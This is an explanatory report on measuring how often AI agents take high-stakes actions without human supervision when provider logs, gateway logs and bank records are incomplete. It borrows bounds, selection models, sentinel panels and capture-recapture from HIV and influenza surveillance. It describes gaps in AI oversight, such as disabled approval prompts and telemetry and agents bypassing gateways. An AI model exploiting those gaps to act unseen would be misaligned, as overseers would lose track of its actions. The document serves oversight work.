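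Saying that a skewed sample should be compared with a different population can also become an excuse when nobody has data on that population. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot histories shared by 6,304 volunteers in the US and India. In the US sample, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of US adults, and 52% had household incomes under $50,000, compared with 30%. The paper reasonably argues that some deviation is to be expected because active AI users are a better benchmark than all adults. This could explain why the sample is young, but it explains the low incomes less convincingly, given that AI use rises with education.

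Even the population of AI users is usually the wrong target for agents, because a few heavy users can make most of the tool calls. To estimate the share of calls that are unsupervised in high-stakes settings, a survey would also have to ask how much each person uses agents and weight their answers accordingly.

### When the behaviour itself keeps people out of the data

Two engineers with the same experience may work on the same product at similar companies in the same sector. One keeps approval prompts and telemetry on, while the other finds both annoying and turns them off. Only the first appears in the log, and no weight based on their recorded characteristics will correct for the second's absence. Statisticians call this non-ignorable selection. There are three main ways to deal with it, and each has a drawback: an imprecise answer, stronger assumptions, or more than one answer.

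#### Manski bounds

The economist Charles Manski's approach is to assume nothing about the missing units. The true share is a weighted average of the share p in the log and the unknown share q outside it:

true share = f × p + (1 − f) × q

Since q is between 0 and 1, the true share lies between f × p and f × p + (1 − f). For the log that covers 10% of deployments and shows 6.3%, the bounds are 0.6% and 90.6%. The same reasoning gave the range of 12% to 52% for the provider that heard back from 600 of the 1,000 customers it asked. The width of the range equals the share of the population missing from the data, so collecting more records narrows the range only if it raises coverage.

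A range of 0.6% to 90.6% may be too wide to guide policy on its own, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions rather than data. Analysts can narrow the range by adding those assumptions one at a time. If unlogged deployments are at least as likely to be cases as logged ones, the lower bound rises to 6.3%. If they are also at most three times as likely, the upper bound falls to 17.6%. The 6.3% lower bound doesn't depend on the second assumption, so readers who reject that assumption can still use it.

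A further problem with using the bounds for agents is that they depend on the share of deployments that the log covers. If an analyst believes this share is between 5% and 20%, the bounds have to allow for 5%. They also assume that the labels are correct, so allowing for classifier errors widens them further.

#### Heckman-type selection models

James Heckman, also an economist, proposed in 1979 to model selection and outcome together. In a version for yes-or-no outcomes, X stands for the recorded characteristics and Z for something that affects only whether a unit is in the data:

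in the data if a + b × X + c × Z + u > 0

a case if g + h × X + v > 0

The terms u and v stand for everything unrecorded, such as an engineer's dislike of interruptions. If they are correlated, selection depends on the behaviour itself. Analysts usually assume that u and v follow a joint normal distribution and estimate their correlation along with the other quantities.

HIV surveys are the best-known test of this approach in epidemiology. Some people refuse the blood test, and those who suspect they are infected may refuse more often. Bärnighausen and colleagues (2011) used the interviewer's identity as Z. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take the test, but an interviewer can't affect whether someone already has HIV. For men in Zambia's 2007 survey, the model gave a prevalence of 21%, compared with 12% from a conventional correction.

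As a simplified example, suppose two interviewers offer an infection test to similar groups of people. The first persuades 60% to take it, and 10% of those tested are positive. The second persuades 90%, and 15% of those tested are positive. If everyone who said yes to the first interviewer would also have said yes to the second, the second reached an extra 30% of people. Positive tests rose from 6% to 13.5% of everyone visited, so the infection rate among the extra people is 7.5 points out of 30, or 25%, compared with 10% among the people who agreed more readily. If the 10% who would refuse both interviewers are also infected at a rate of 25%, overall prevalence is 16%.

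That last step is an extrapolation. Without an assumption about the rate among the people who refuse everyone, the prevalence could be anywhere from 13.5% to 23.5%. A Heckman model estimates that rate by assuming a normal distribution, but another distribution that fits the tested people just as well could give a different answer. Nobody could check the 21% figure for Zambia directly, because that would have meant testing the men who refused.

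Z can also be a poor choice. If the survey organisers send their most persuasive interviewers to districts where HIV is common, those interviewers will find more infections for reasons unrelated to reluctance. Analysts can check whether Z affects participation, but they can't prove from the data that Z has no other connection with the outcome.

Such a variable is hard to find for agents. Whether Claude Code's telemetry is on by default depends on which cloud a customer connects through, so the choice of cloud affects participation. But that choice is probably correlated with a company's size and security rules, which also affect supervision. It would be better for a provider to create the variable through randomization, for example by offering a randomly chosen half of its users a reward for sharing their sessions.

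Suppose 10% of users share their sessions without the reward and 20% with it, and that 12% and 16% of the shared sessions are unsupervised. If each user has the same number of sessions, the extra 10% of users leave 20% of their sessions unsupervised, which suggests that users who are more reluctant to share supervise less. However, 80% of users don't share even with the reward, whereas only 10% of people refused both interviewers in the HIV example. Without a statistical model, the unsupervised share of all sessions could be anywhere from 3.2% to 83.2%, so a precise estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. The experiment would also miss people who run an AI model on their own machines, because they never see the offer.

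#### Sensitivity analysis by odds ratio

Instead of trying to estimate how strongly the behaviour affects selection, an analyst can assume a range of strengths and report the result for each. Bradley and colleagues describe selection with a logistic model in which the log-odds of being in the data shift by a fixed amount β when a unit is a case. The corresponding odds ratio, OR = e^β, compares the odds that a case is in the log with the odds that a non-case is. By the symmetry of odds ratios, it also links the share of cases inside the log, p, to the share outside it, q:

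q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] / OR

The true share is then f × p + (1 − f) × q, as before. For the log that covers 10% of deployments and shows 6.3%, the results are:

| Odds ratio | Chance that a case is logged | Chance that a non-case is logged | True share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 1/2 | 6% | 11% | 11.3% |
| 1/4 | 3% | 12% | 19.7% |
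| 1/10 | 2% | 15% | 36.8% |

Such a table gives readers something concrete to argue about. Someone who thinks that at least a fifth of deployments are cases has to believe that non-cases are nearly four times as likely to be logged. That isn't far-fetched, since the odds ratio was about 0.23 over all six steps in the earlier example, where unsupervised sessions were less likely to survive each step into a dataset.

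The weakness of this method is that the analyst chooses the range. A provider that considered only odds ratios from 1/2 to 2 would report 3.6% to 11.3%, which looks informative but depends on a choice that nothing in the log supports. Meng suggests choosing the range from similar datasets in which the truth later became available. For agents, a few organisations could count all their own deployments and compare those in the provider's log with those missing from it. Organisations willing to do this are probably more careful than most, so their odds ratios would be only a starting point. Using a single ratio also treats all missing deployments alike, even though a bank with zero retention and a hobbyist with a private model are missing for different reasons.

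### Which way the bias probably runs

Sampling by session overrepresents heavy users, which pushes some estimates up. If a provider samples 1% of sessions, a user with 10 sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, and a user with 500 has a 99% chance. Since experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more, the people in such a sample will auto-approve more than users in general. This is an error only if the estimate is meant to describe users or deployments rather than sessions, because heavy users do account for more of the sessions. The error is easy to correct, since the provider knows how many sessions each user had and can weight accordingly.

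The mix of customers is harder to correct using a company's own logs. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but 33% for coding, so Anthropic's logs probably overrepresent software work. Whether this raises or lowers the estimate depends on how people supervise agents in other fields, where far less data exists.

Leaving self-hosted agents out of the data probably makes estimates of unsupervised use too low. No provider sets their defaults, and many people who run them have probably chosen to do without approval prompts. The estimates could instead be too high, because some self-hosting organisations, such as a defence contractor with a closed network, may supervise their agents very strictly.

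The effect of leaving out zero-retention customers is less clear. Their absence probably makes high-stakes actions look rarer than they are. But the hospitals, banks and law firms among them tend to have approval rules and auditors, so they may leave a smaller share of those actions unsupervised.

These errors could cancel or add up. Suppose logs cover 60% of high-stakes actions, and 20% of the logged actions are unsupervised. The rest come from zero-retention customers, where 10% are unsupervised, and self-hosted agents, where 70% are. If those two groups account for 30% and 10% of all high-stakes actions, the true unsupervised share is 22%, close to the logged 20%. If they account for 20% each, the true share is 28%. If they account for 35% and 5%, it is 19%, slightly below the logged rate.

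Experience with surveys suggests that the direction of the error can't be assumed. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with a benchmark. The estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high. Seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, but most of the statistically significant errors overall were overestimates.

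## Tracking the trend with a fixed panel of organisations

An estimate with a stable bias can still reveal a trend, but the bias in providers' logs changes as their customers, products and default settings do. Epidemiologists reduce this problem with sentinel surveillance, in which they collect the same measurements from the same places at regular intervals. NCBI's *Sentinel Surveillance* describes one form of it as studying disease rates in a specific group to estimate trends in a larger population.

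### How clinics track influenza

The United States tracks influenza partly through ILINet, a network of clinics and other outpatient providers. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 providers report each week how many visits were for influenza-like illness and how many visits they had in total. CDC divides the first number by the second so that a week with more patients overall doesn't look like an outbreak.

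Influenza-like illness means a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The definition needs no laboratory test, so it also includes other infections, but every clinic can apply it the same way. CDC compares the share of visits for this illness each week with a baseline, the average share in weeks with little influenza over three seasons, plus two standard deviations. The national baseline for 2025–26 is 3.1%.

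In 2018, about 2,200 of the network's more than 3,500 providers reported in a given week, according to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*. Gaps in reporting can create a false trend. Suppose 100 emergency departments normally record influenza-like illness in 6% of visits, and 100 family practices with the same number of visits record it in 2%. The average is 4%. If half the emergency departments don't report one week, the average falls to 3.3%, although no fewer people are ill.

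For its map of activity in each state, CDC therefore recalculates the baseline every week to match the providers that reported. It uses each provider's own history or, if that is too short, the usual figure for that type of practice. In the example, the baseline would also fall to 3.3%, and the week would correctly look normal.

CDC has also changed the case definition, which until the 2021–22 season excluded illnesses with a known cause other than influenza. A patient with a fever, a cough and a positive test for another virus now counts, so analysts can't compare seasons before and after the change without an adjustment.

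### What household surveys revealed about HIV clinics

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, health authorities have tracked HIV by testing pregnant women at selected antenatal clinics every year or so. For a long time they used the results to estimate prevalence among all adults. They chose the clinics for convenience, often near towns or major roads. Montana, Mishra and Hong (2008) explain in *Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys* that choosing clinics this way makes it impossible to calculate a valid margin of error.

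From 2001, national household surveys began testing representative samples of adults, which made it possible to check the clinic figures. Gouws, Mishra and Fowler (2008), in *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic*, surveillance, compared the two sources in 26 countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The clinic-based estimates were generally about 20% too high, but the error varied widely:

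| Area | Household survey | Clinic-based estimate | Survey divided by clinic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Tanzania | 10.9% | 11.2% | 0.97 |
| Rural Kenya | 5.6% | 8.6% | 0.65 |
| Rural Ethiopia | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.37 |
| Rural Central African Republic | 4.7% | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| Rural Uganda | 5.7% | 4.3% | 1.33 |

Gouws and colleagues recommend shifting a country's clinic-based curve to match its household survey in the survey year, or multiplying the clinic figures by about 0.8 if the country has no survey. Such corrections work well on average but can be far off in a particular place. In the rural Central African Republic, where clinic data were sparse, the corrected estimate was still around 13%, nearly three times the survey's figure.

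Location explains much of the gap. In Ethiopia, 5.3% of women tested at the clinics had HIV, compared with 1.9% of women in the household survey. Montana and colleagues found a prevalence of 4.3% among surveyed women who lived within 15 kilometres of a clinic.

Referrals can also distort the figures. Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues (2006), in *A population-based study of human immunodeficiency virus in south India*, tested 12,617 people in Guntur district. India's official method implied 2.5 times as many infections as their survey did. One reason was that private doctors sent pregnant women with known or suspected HIV to the public hospitals that served as sentinel sites. Among recently pregnant women, prevalence was 3.6% in those who had used these hospitals and 1.1% in those who hadn't.

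In 2007, India's national estimate of HIV infections fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million. amfAR (2007), an AIDS research foundation, reports that the new figure drew on a household survey that tested more than 100,000 people. The authorities had also expanded the surveillance system from 155 sites in 1998 to 1,164 in 2006, according to a fact sheet from AIDS Data Hub. India's health minister said that applying the new method to earlier years showed only a marginal decline, according to Rediff's *India's HIV/AIDS affected reduced to half in revised figures*, which suggests that most of the drop came from the change in method. To keep the series comparable, officials also revised the estimates back to 2002, according to UNAIDS's *2.5 million people living with HIV in India* (2007).

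These comparisons led many researchers to trust clinic data for the trend in HIV prevalence but not for its level. Marsh (2011), in a doctoral thesis on this surveillance, wrote that the reliability of the trend was routinely accepted but rarely tested. Eaton, Rehle and colleagues (2014) tested it in *Recent HIV prevalence trends among pregnant women and all women in sub-Saharan Africa*, using repeated household surveys in 13 countries. Between 2003–2008 and 2009–2012, prevalence fell from 6.5% to 5.3% among pregnant women but only from 8.4% to 8.3% among all women.

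A likely reason is that infections were shifting to older women, who are less often pregnant. Prevalence fell among women under 25 and rose among those aged 35 to 49, who made up 29% of all women but only 15% of pregnant women. Reweighting the pregnant women by age barely changed their trend, because older pregnant women were less likely to have HIV than other women of the same age. The surveys included few pregnant women, and the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. The difference is still a good reason to check a sentinel trend against a random sample every few years, instead of calibrating the level once and assuming the correction will last.

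### Designing the panel for agents

For AI agents, the sentinel sites would be organisations. Unlike a model provider, an organisation can count all its agents, whichever company's models they use, including agents that run under zero data retention or on a privately run model. It also holds the approval records needed to confirm whether a person reviewed an action.

A modest panel might have 40 sites: eight each of hospitals, banks, utilities, law firms and software firms. Mistakes in the first four sectors can seriously harm patients, customers or clients. Software firms already use agents heavily, so changes in supervision may appear there first.

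The organisers should choose organisations at random so they can calculate a margin of error. They could take an official list for each sector, such as licensed banks, divide it into large and small organisations, and put each group in random order. They would then invite organisations from the top of each group until they had enough, recording every refusal. Organisations without agents should also join and report zero, because a panel of current users would miss those that start using them later.

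The weekly form has to be short enough for people to keep filling it in. ILINet's requires little more than the number of patients with influenza-like illness in each age group and the total number of patients, as CDC's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet* (2019) shows. A form for agents could ask for:

- the number of agent actions, sessions and active deployments;
- the number of high-stakes actions;
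- how many of those a person approved, a standing rule allowed, another model allowed, or nothing checked;
- the number of sessions by new and by experienced users;
- any agents or days missing from the logs.

Analysts should report both the total number of agent actions, which shows how much agents are doing, and the share of high-stakes actions that are unsupervised. Growth in harmless file reads can't lower that share.

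Automatic counts also need checking. Each week, a trained reviewer at each site could compare about 15 randomly chosen sessions with the approval records, or about 200 sessions per site each quarter. A session would count as a case if it included at least one unsupervised high-stakes action.

The case definition should stay fixed for several years. If a new product makes a change unavoidable, every site should report under both definitions for at least a quarter.

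Organisations will also leave, and a single departure can matter a great deal. Suppose 40 equally weighted sites average 2%, but at one of them 20% of sessions are cases. If that site leaves, the average drops to 1.5% although no organisation has changed its practices. Four rules limit the damage:

- Analysts calculate each change only from sites that reported in both periods.
- They never count a missing report as zero.
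- A departing site's replacement is the next organisation on the random list for the same sector and size.
- The organisers ask every departing site for its reasons and a final report, since it may be leaving because an agent caused an accident.

Lack of money can also shrink a panel. Gregson, Mugurungi and colleagues (2017), in *Documenting and explaining the HIV decline in east Zimbabwe*, describe a long-running study of the general population that dropped four of its 12 sites for lack of funds. All four were agricultural estates or subsistence farming areas, so the cut also changed the mix of places studied. The study is also a useful model because it tested pregnant women at local clinics alongside the general population, which let the researchers measure the bias in the clinic data repeatedly.

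### Separating behaviour from the mix of users

A fixed panel keeps the same organisations in the data, but their users and tasks still change, which can have a large effect on raw telemetry. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%, roughly the rates that Anthropic found in Claude Code. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the average is 30%. If new users' share rises to 80%, the average falls to 24%, even though neither group's rate has changed.

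To separate a change in the mix from a change in behaviour, analysts can use a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 under the name "components of a difference between two rates", as Mori, Sugano and colleagues (2011) recall in *A Note on the Decomposition Technique of Economic Indices*. Let w be a group's share of sessions and r its rate of auto-approval, with 1 and 2 marking the earlier and later periods:

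change due to mix = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (r₁ + r₂) / 2

change due to behaviour = Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (w₁ + w₂) / 2

The two parts always add up to the total change. In the example, the mix contributes 0.3 × 20% − 0.3 × 40% = −6 points, and behaviour contributes nothing.

The method is most useful when the two parts have opposite signs. Suppose the mix shifts in the same way, but the rate also rises from 20% to 25% among new users and from 40% to 50% among experienced users. The average is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, the same as before.

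| Group | Due to mix | Due to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New users | +6.75 points | +3.25 points |
| Experienced users | −13.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Total | −6.75 points | +6.75 points |

A regulator looking only at the average would see no change, even though both groups had become a quarter more likely to let agents run without approval.

The types of work people do with agents also change. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. The average task's estimated value rose by 27%, while the increases for building, operating and fixing software were each between 32% and 43%. The average may have risen less because lower-value kinds of work became more common, or because other kinds of work gained less value. Kitagawa's method could show how much each contributed.

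The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Someone who auto-approves 20% of sessions as a beginner and 40% a year later has changed their behaviour, but the calculation counts this as a change in the mix of users because they have moved out of the beginner group. If sites give each user a lasting pseudonym, analysts can follow the same people and measure such changes directly. Differences that nobody records, such as a new manager's attitude to risk, will still appear as changes in behaviour within the groups.

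### How many organisations the panel needs

Forty sites that each check 200 sessions a quarter provide 8,000 sessions, which sounds like plenty. But sessions from the same organisation tend to be alike because they share rules, software and managers. Statisticians measure this with the intra-site correlation, or ICC, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between sites. With m sessions per site, the loss of precision is:

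design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The panel's 8,000 sessions then give an estimate about as precise as one from 730 sessions (8,000 / 10.95) drawn at random across all organisations.

Now suppose the true share of sessions with an unsupervised high-stakes action rises from 2% to 3%. If the organisers recruit a new set of 40 sites for the second measurement, the standard error of the change is:

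√(0.02 × 0.98 / 730 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 730) = 0.0082

The margin of error is about twice that, or 1.6 percentage points, so the estimated change would usually fall between −0.6 and +2.6 points. A standard significance test would detect the rise only about 23% of the time.

Checking more sessions at each site adds little to the effective sample. With an ICC of 0.05, sessions from one site are worth at most 20 independent ones, however many are checked, so 40 sites can never provide an effective sample above 800. Cutting the checks from 200 sessions per site to 50 would reduce the effective sample only from 730 to 580. If money is short, the panel's organisers should therefore check fewer sessions per site before dropping any sites.

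Returning to the same sites helps much more. A hospital with unusually strict rules is likely to have strict rules next year too, so comparing it with itself removes a difference that would otherwise add noise. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates and c is the correlation between the same sites' results in the two periods, then:

variance of the change = V₁ + V₂ − 2 × c × √(V₁ × V₂)

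If the sites' true rates have a correlation of 0.9, random variation in which sessions the reviewers check lowers c to about 0.82. The standard error then falls from 0.82 to 0.36 points. These are the approximate results for several designs:

| Sites and sessions per site | Sites in second period | Usual range of the estimated change | Chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 200 | New | −0.6 to 2.6 points | 23% |
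| 40 × 2,000 | New | −0.5 to 2.5 points | 25% |
| 160 × 50 | New | 0.1 to 1.9 points | 59% |
| 210 × 200 | New | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 80% |
| 40 × 200 | Same | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 79% |
| 80 × 200 | Same | 0.5 to 1.5 points | 98% |

Measuring the same 40 sites twice is thus about as good at detecting the change as measuring two separate sets of 210. The advantage depends on how stable the sites' true rates are. If the correlation between those rates at the two measurements is only 0.5, the chance of detecting the rise with the same 40 sites falls from 79% to 38%.

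Nobody has published an ICC for unsupervised agent actions. When Dandona and colleagues planned their HIV survey of 66 neighbourhoods and villages, with about 190 participants in each, they assumed a design effect of 2.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.008. Organisations probably differ from one another more than villages do, because one administrator can switch off approval prompts for everyone. With an ICC of 0.3, 40 sites would give an effective sample of only about 130 sessions.

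When the average rate is 2%, even an ICC of 0.05 means that rates vary widely between sites. Their standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so most sites would have to be near zero and a few much higher. Calculations that assume a normal distribution are rough in that case, so a pilot should measure the variation before anyone settles on 40 sites.

The sites' figures will also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as a new reviewer or a gap in the logs. Eaton and Bao (2017) found such errors in HIV data from antenatal clinics in nine African countries. When their model allowed only for sampling error, its 95% prediction intervals contained 69% of the clinic results held back for testing. After they added a term for other errors, which typically made the error variance 2.7 times as large, the intervals contained about 90%. Analysts of an agent panel could estimate a similar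 term from how erratically each site's figures move between quarters.

### Volunteers, observation and newcomers

Organisations that agree to report are probably better governed than those that refuse. Inviting organisations at random doesn't solve this, because they can still decline. This can distort the panel's estimate of the trend as well as the level. Suppose organisations willing to join account for 20% of all sessions, and their rate rises from 2% to 3%, while the rate among the rest rises from 4% to 8%. The panel's rate rises by half, but the overall rate nearly doubles, from 3.6% to 7%. Multiplying the panel's figures by 1.8 would match the true level in the first year but give only 5.4% in the second.

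Weighting by size and sector can't correct for how carefully each organisation is run, so compulsory participation would be more effective. According to the CDC, US hospitals must already report weekly respiratory virus data to participate in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Bank and utility regulators could impose a similar duty on a random sample of the companies they supervise. Law and software firms would be harder to compel, so their results would need more cautious interpretation.

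Reporting may also change what organisations do, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. A bank that has to count its unsupervised payments every week may start requiring approval for them. The panel would then show a decline that hadn't happened elsewhere. Organisations might also relabel risky actions as routine because their managers dislike the totals.

To measure this effect, the organisers could recruit all the sites at once but have a randomly chosen half start reporting six months later. If the early sites are at 2% when the late ones first report 3%, the difference suggests that reporting lowered the rate by a third. But with only 20 sites in each half, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points, so this test could detect only a very large effect. A better check is to obtain logs from before the invitation, where they exist, and compare each site with its own past.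 Collecting the data automatically would also give staff fewer reminders that the rate is being measured.

Finally, the fastest growth may occur in places the panel doesn't include, as when HIV shifted towards women who seldom attended antenatal clinics. A panel drawn in 2026 has no companies founded in 2028, and it never includes hobbyists who run trading agents from home. The organisers can draw an extra random group of newly registered organisations each year and publish its results separately at first. Adding those results to the old series immediately would repeat the problem with India's expanding network, where a change in the average could come from the new sites. Covering people who use agents outside any organisation requires a different data source, because no employer can report what they do.

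## Estimating what no log recorded by comparing overlapping lists

People who use agents outside any organisation may still leave traces in a provider's log or a bank's records. Both lists are incomplete, but their overlap can be used to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then take a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

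### The two-list estimate

Suppose a provider's log holds 1,200 unsupervised payments that agents made in one month, the receiving banks' records hold 900, and 300 payments are in both. Together the lists show 1,200 + 900 − 300 = 1,800 different payments. The provider's log holds 300 of the banks' 900 payments, or a third. If it also holds a third of all the unsupervised payments made that month, agents made 3,600, and half of those are in neither list.

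Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of payments in both, and N the unknown total. The argument treats the log's share of the banks' list, m / n₂, as equal to its share of the whole population, n₁ / N. Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 1,200 × 900 / 300 = 3,600

This estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it has no finite value when the lists don't overlap at all. Chapman's correction reduces the first problem and removes the second:

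N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 1,201 × 901 / 301 − 1 = 3,594

The correction hardly changes the estimate for lists this long, but with lists of only 12 and 9 payments and an overlap of 3, it would lower the estimate from 36 to 31.5.

The usual margin of error for the estimate of 3,594 is about 290 payments either way, but it allows only for chance. It assumes that a payment in one list is no more or less likely to be in the other. To see what happens otherwise, divide the payments into four groups:

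| | In the banks' records | Not in the banks' records |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's log | 300 | 900 |
| Not in the provider's log | 600 | Unknown |

The odds ratio between the lists is (300 × unknown) / (900 × 600). It equals 1 if the lists are independent, and rearranging it gives:

unknown = odds ratio × 900 × 600 / 300 = odds ratio × 1,800

The banks' records hold 25% of the payments in the provider's log. The odds ratio determines what share they hold of the payments missing from it:

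| Odds ratio | Share of unlogged payments in the banks' records | Payments in neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 900 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 25% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 14% | 3,600 | 5,400 |

The two lists can't show which row is right. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) explains that every possible strength of dependence fits the observed counts equally well. Chapman's correction doesn't solve this, because the estimates with and without it are both too low when appearing in one list makes appearing in the other more likely (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2015).

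### Checking the assumptions against real lists

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for the method: the population is closed, the analyst can match records correctly, the sources are independent, and everyone has the same chance of appearing in a source. Four kinds of list could be available for agents:

| List | What it records | What it misses |
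|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | Calls to the provider's models | Zero-retention customers, self-hosted agents |
| Gateway log | Requests that an organisation routes through shared software, called a gateway | Agents that bypass the gateway |
| Receiving service's record | Payments, messages or changes that arrived | Usually, whether an agent was responsible and whether a person checked |
| Employer's inventory | Agents that the employer knows about | Agents that staff set up without telling anyone |

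An inventory contains deployments and a bank's record contains payments, so the analyst would have to match each payment to the deployment that made it before comparing the lists. A bank also can't list unsupervised agent payments unless something in the payment identifies the agent and someone supplies the approval record.

Past actions, like deaths, form a closed population, because a payment made on November 3 can't later leave it. Deployments start and stop, so a provider's list from early November and an employer's list from late December would describe different populations. Even for payments, both lists have to use the same kind of date. If the log uses the date of the call and the bank uses the date the money arrived, some payments will fall in different months. Losing 30 of the 300 matches this way would raise the estimate from 3,600 to 4,000. *Wider applications for dual and multiple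 system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) discusses ways to use lists whose periods or regions only partly overlap.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that its estimate would be too high if the matching procedure failed to recognise children in the second count. In the payments example, missing 60 true matches would raise the estimate to 4,500, while mistakenly matching 60 pairs of different payments would lower it to 3,000. False matches are a particular risk with agents because they may send several identical payments to one supplier on the same day. An identifier shared by both lists would prevent most of these errors.

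A provider's log and a gateway log are the least likely to be independent, because the same requests pass through both. An agent that bypasses the gateway to use a model on the engineer's own computer is missing from both lists. A provider's log and a bank's records are a better pair, since turning off telemetry doesn't affect what the bank records, but they could still be dependent. The estimate will be too low if large companies are more likely to appear in both lists, and too high if zero-retention customers are missing from the provider's log but use banks that keep especially good records.

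In health data, the dependence can arise because the same people report to more than one list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the practitioners who code a diagnosis in France's hospital database are often also responsible for reporting the case to the other registers. A practitioner who overlooks a case may leave it out of both the database and the registers.

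Lists also become dependent when some cases are more likely than others to appear on them, as *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes. Suppose agents at large firms make 1,000 payments in total, agents at small firms make another 1,000, and two lists independently record 80% of the large firms' payments and 20% of the small firms'. Each list then has 1,000 payments, with 680 on both, and the estimated total is 1,471 instead of 2,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct total of 1,000 for each. This works only if the analyst knows which characteristic affects the chance of appearing and both lists record it.

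The method works if the two lists are independent and at least one is equally likely to catch every action. Suppose agents on a provider's models make 2,000 payments, of which the provider's log catches 1,200, and self-hosted agents make another 1,000, of which it catches none. If the banks' records catch 30% of each group, they hold 900 payments, 360 of which are also in the provider's log. The estimate is 1,200 × 900 / 360 = 3,000, which is the true total. But the method can't count a group that neither list could ever catch. If the self-hosted agents paid only in cryptocurrency and never appeared in the banks' records, the estimate would be 2,000.

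### Three or more lists

With three lists, an analyst can allow for some dependence. An action can appear in any combination of the lists, which gives eight groups, and the analyst can count all but the group that appears in none. A log-linear model describes the expected number in each group:

log(expected count) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃ + d × x₁x₂x₃

Each x is 1 if the action is in that list and 0 if it isn't. The b terms allow for lists of different lengths, the c terms for dependence between pairs of lists, and d for a three-way interaction. For actions in no list, every x is 0, so the expected number is e^a.

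The model has eight unknowns but only seven observed counts, so analysts usually set d to zero. This assumes that the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same among actions in list 3 as among actions missing from it. Nobody can check this assumption, because calculating the second odds ratio requires the number of actions in no list. A fourth list doesn't solve the problem, because the model then has 16 unknowns and 15 observed counts.

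Jones, Hickman and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014). They used English records from 2009–10 of people who used opiates or crack cocaine. Lists from drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation held 192,551 people between them. Four models fitted the seven counts perfectly:

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| No three-way interaction | 927,000 |
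| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |

The usual rule would select the first model. Its estimate is more than three times the published one and implies that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, a rate that experts considered infeasible. When Jones and colleagues added a fourth list, from prisons, the best-fitting standard model gave an estimate of 1,614,000.

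Analysts often choose among models with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Zhang and colleagues object that such criteria assess only how well a model fits the groups that were counted, which gives no information about the dependence that determines the missing group. Comparing many models can also falsely suggest that the analyst has covered every possibility. In one simulated example with three lists, none of the possible log-linear models gave an estimate between 310,000 and 860,000, although every number in that range was equally consistent with the data.

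### Lists that pass cases to one another

The drug-use lists were dependent partly because courts put some arrested people on probation and criminal justice agencies refer people to treatment. Jones and colleagues call people who reach a second list this way "precaptured". They compare this to moving some fish from the first catch directly into the second. Those fish can't be used to estimate how many others are in the lake.

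Suppose the banks in the payments example report 200 suspicious payments to the provider, which adds them to its log. This raises the log to 1,400 payments and the overlap to 500, so the estimate falls from 3,600 to 2,520 even though the actual number of payments hasn't changed. An employer creates the same problem if it compiles its inventory of agents from a provider's invoices.

Adding a term for each pair of lists doesn't always fix this. Jones and colleagues simulated two populations of 200,000 with different patterns of referral. The standard choice of model gave 173,800 for the first and 306,500 for the second. For the second, none of the models that fitted the data gave a 95% interval containing the true number. A model built around the actual referrals gave 199,800, but building it requires knowing how the lists were compiled. For agents, each list should therefore record where every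 entry came from and when it was added, so that analysts can remove the referrals.

### A test on agents' own logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from every log of a system that runs agents. The paper reports five studies, each with preregistered criteria. A separate ledger, which the estimation method could not access, recorded every action, so the true number was known. To pass, the method had to produce 95% intervals that contained the true number at least 90% of the time.

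In the first four studies, AI agents handled tickets about either customers' orders or computer infrastructure. Three sources recorded their actions: a log from the software running the agent, a gateway log, and an end-state record. The end-state record compares the system before and after the work and includes outgoing mail, so it shows an action's lasting effects. The logs were complete, and Theodoro then simulated losing some records.

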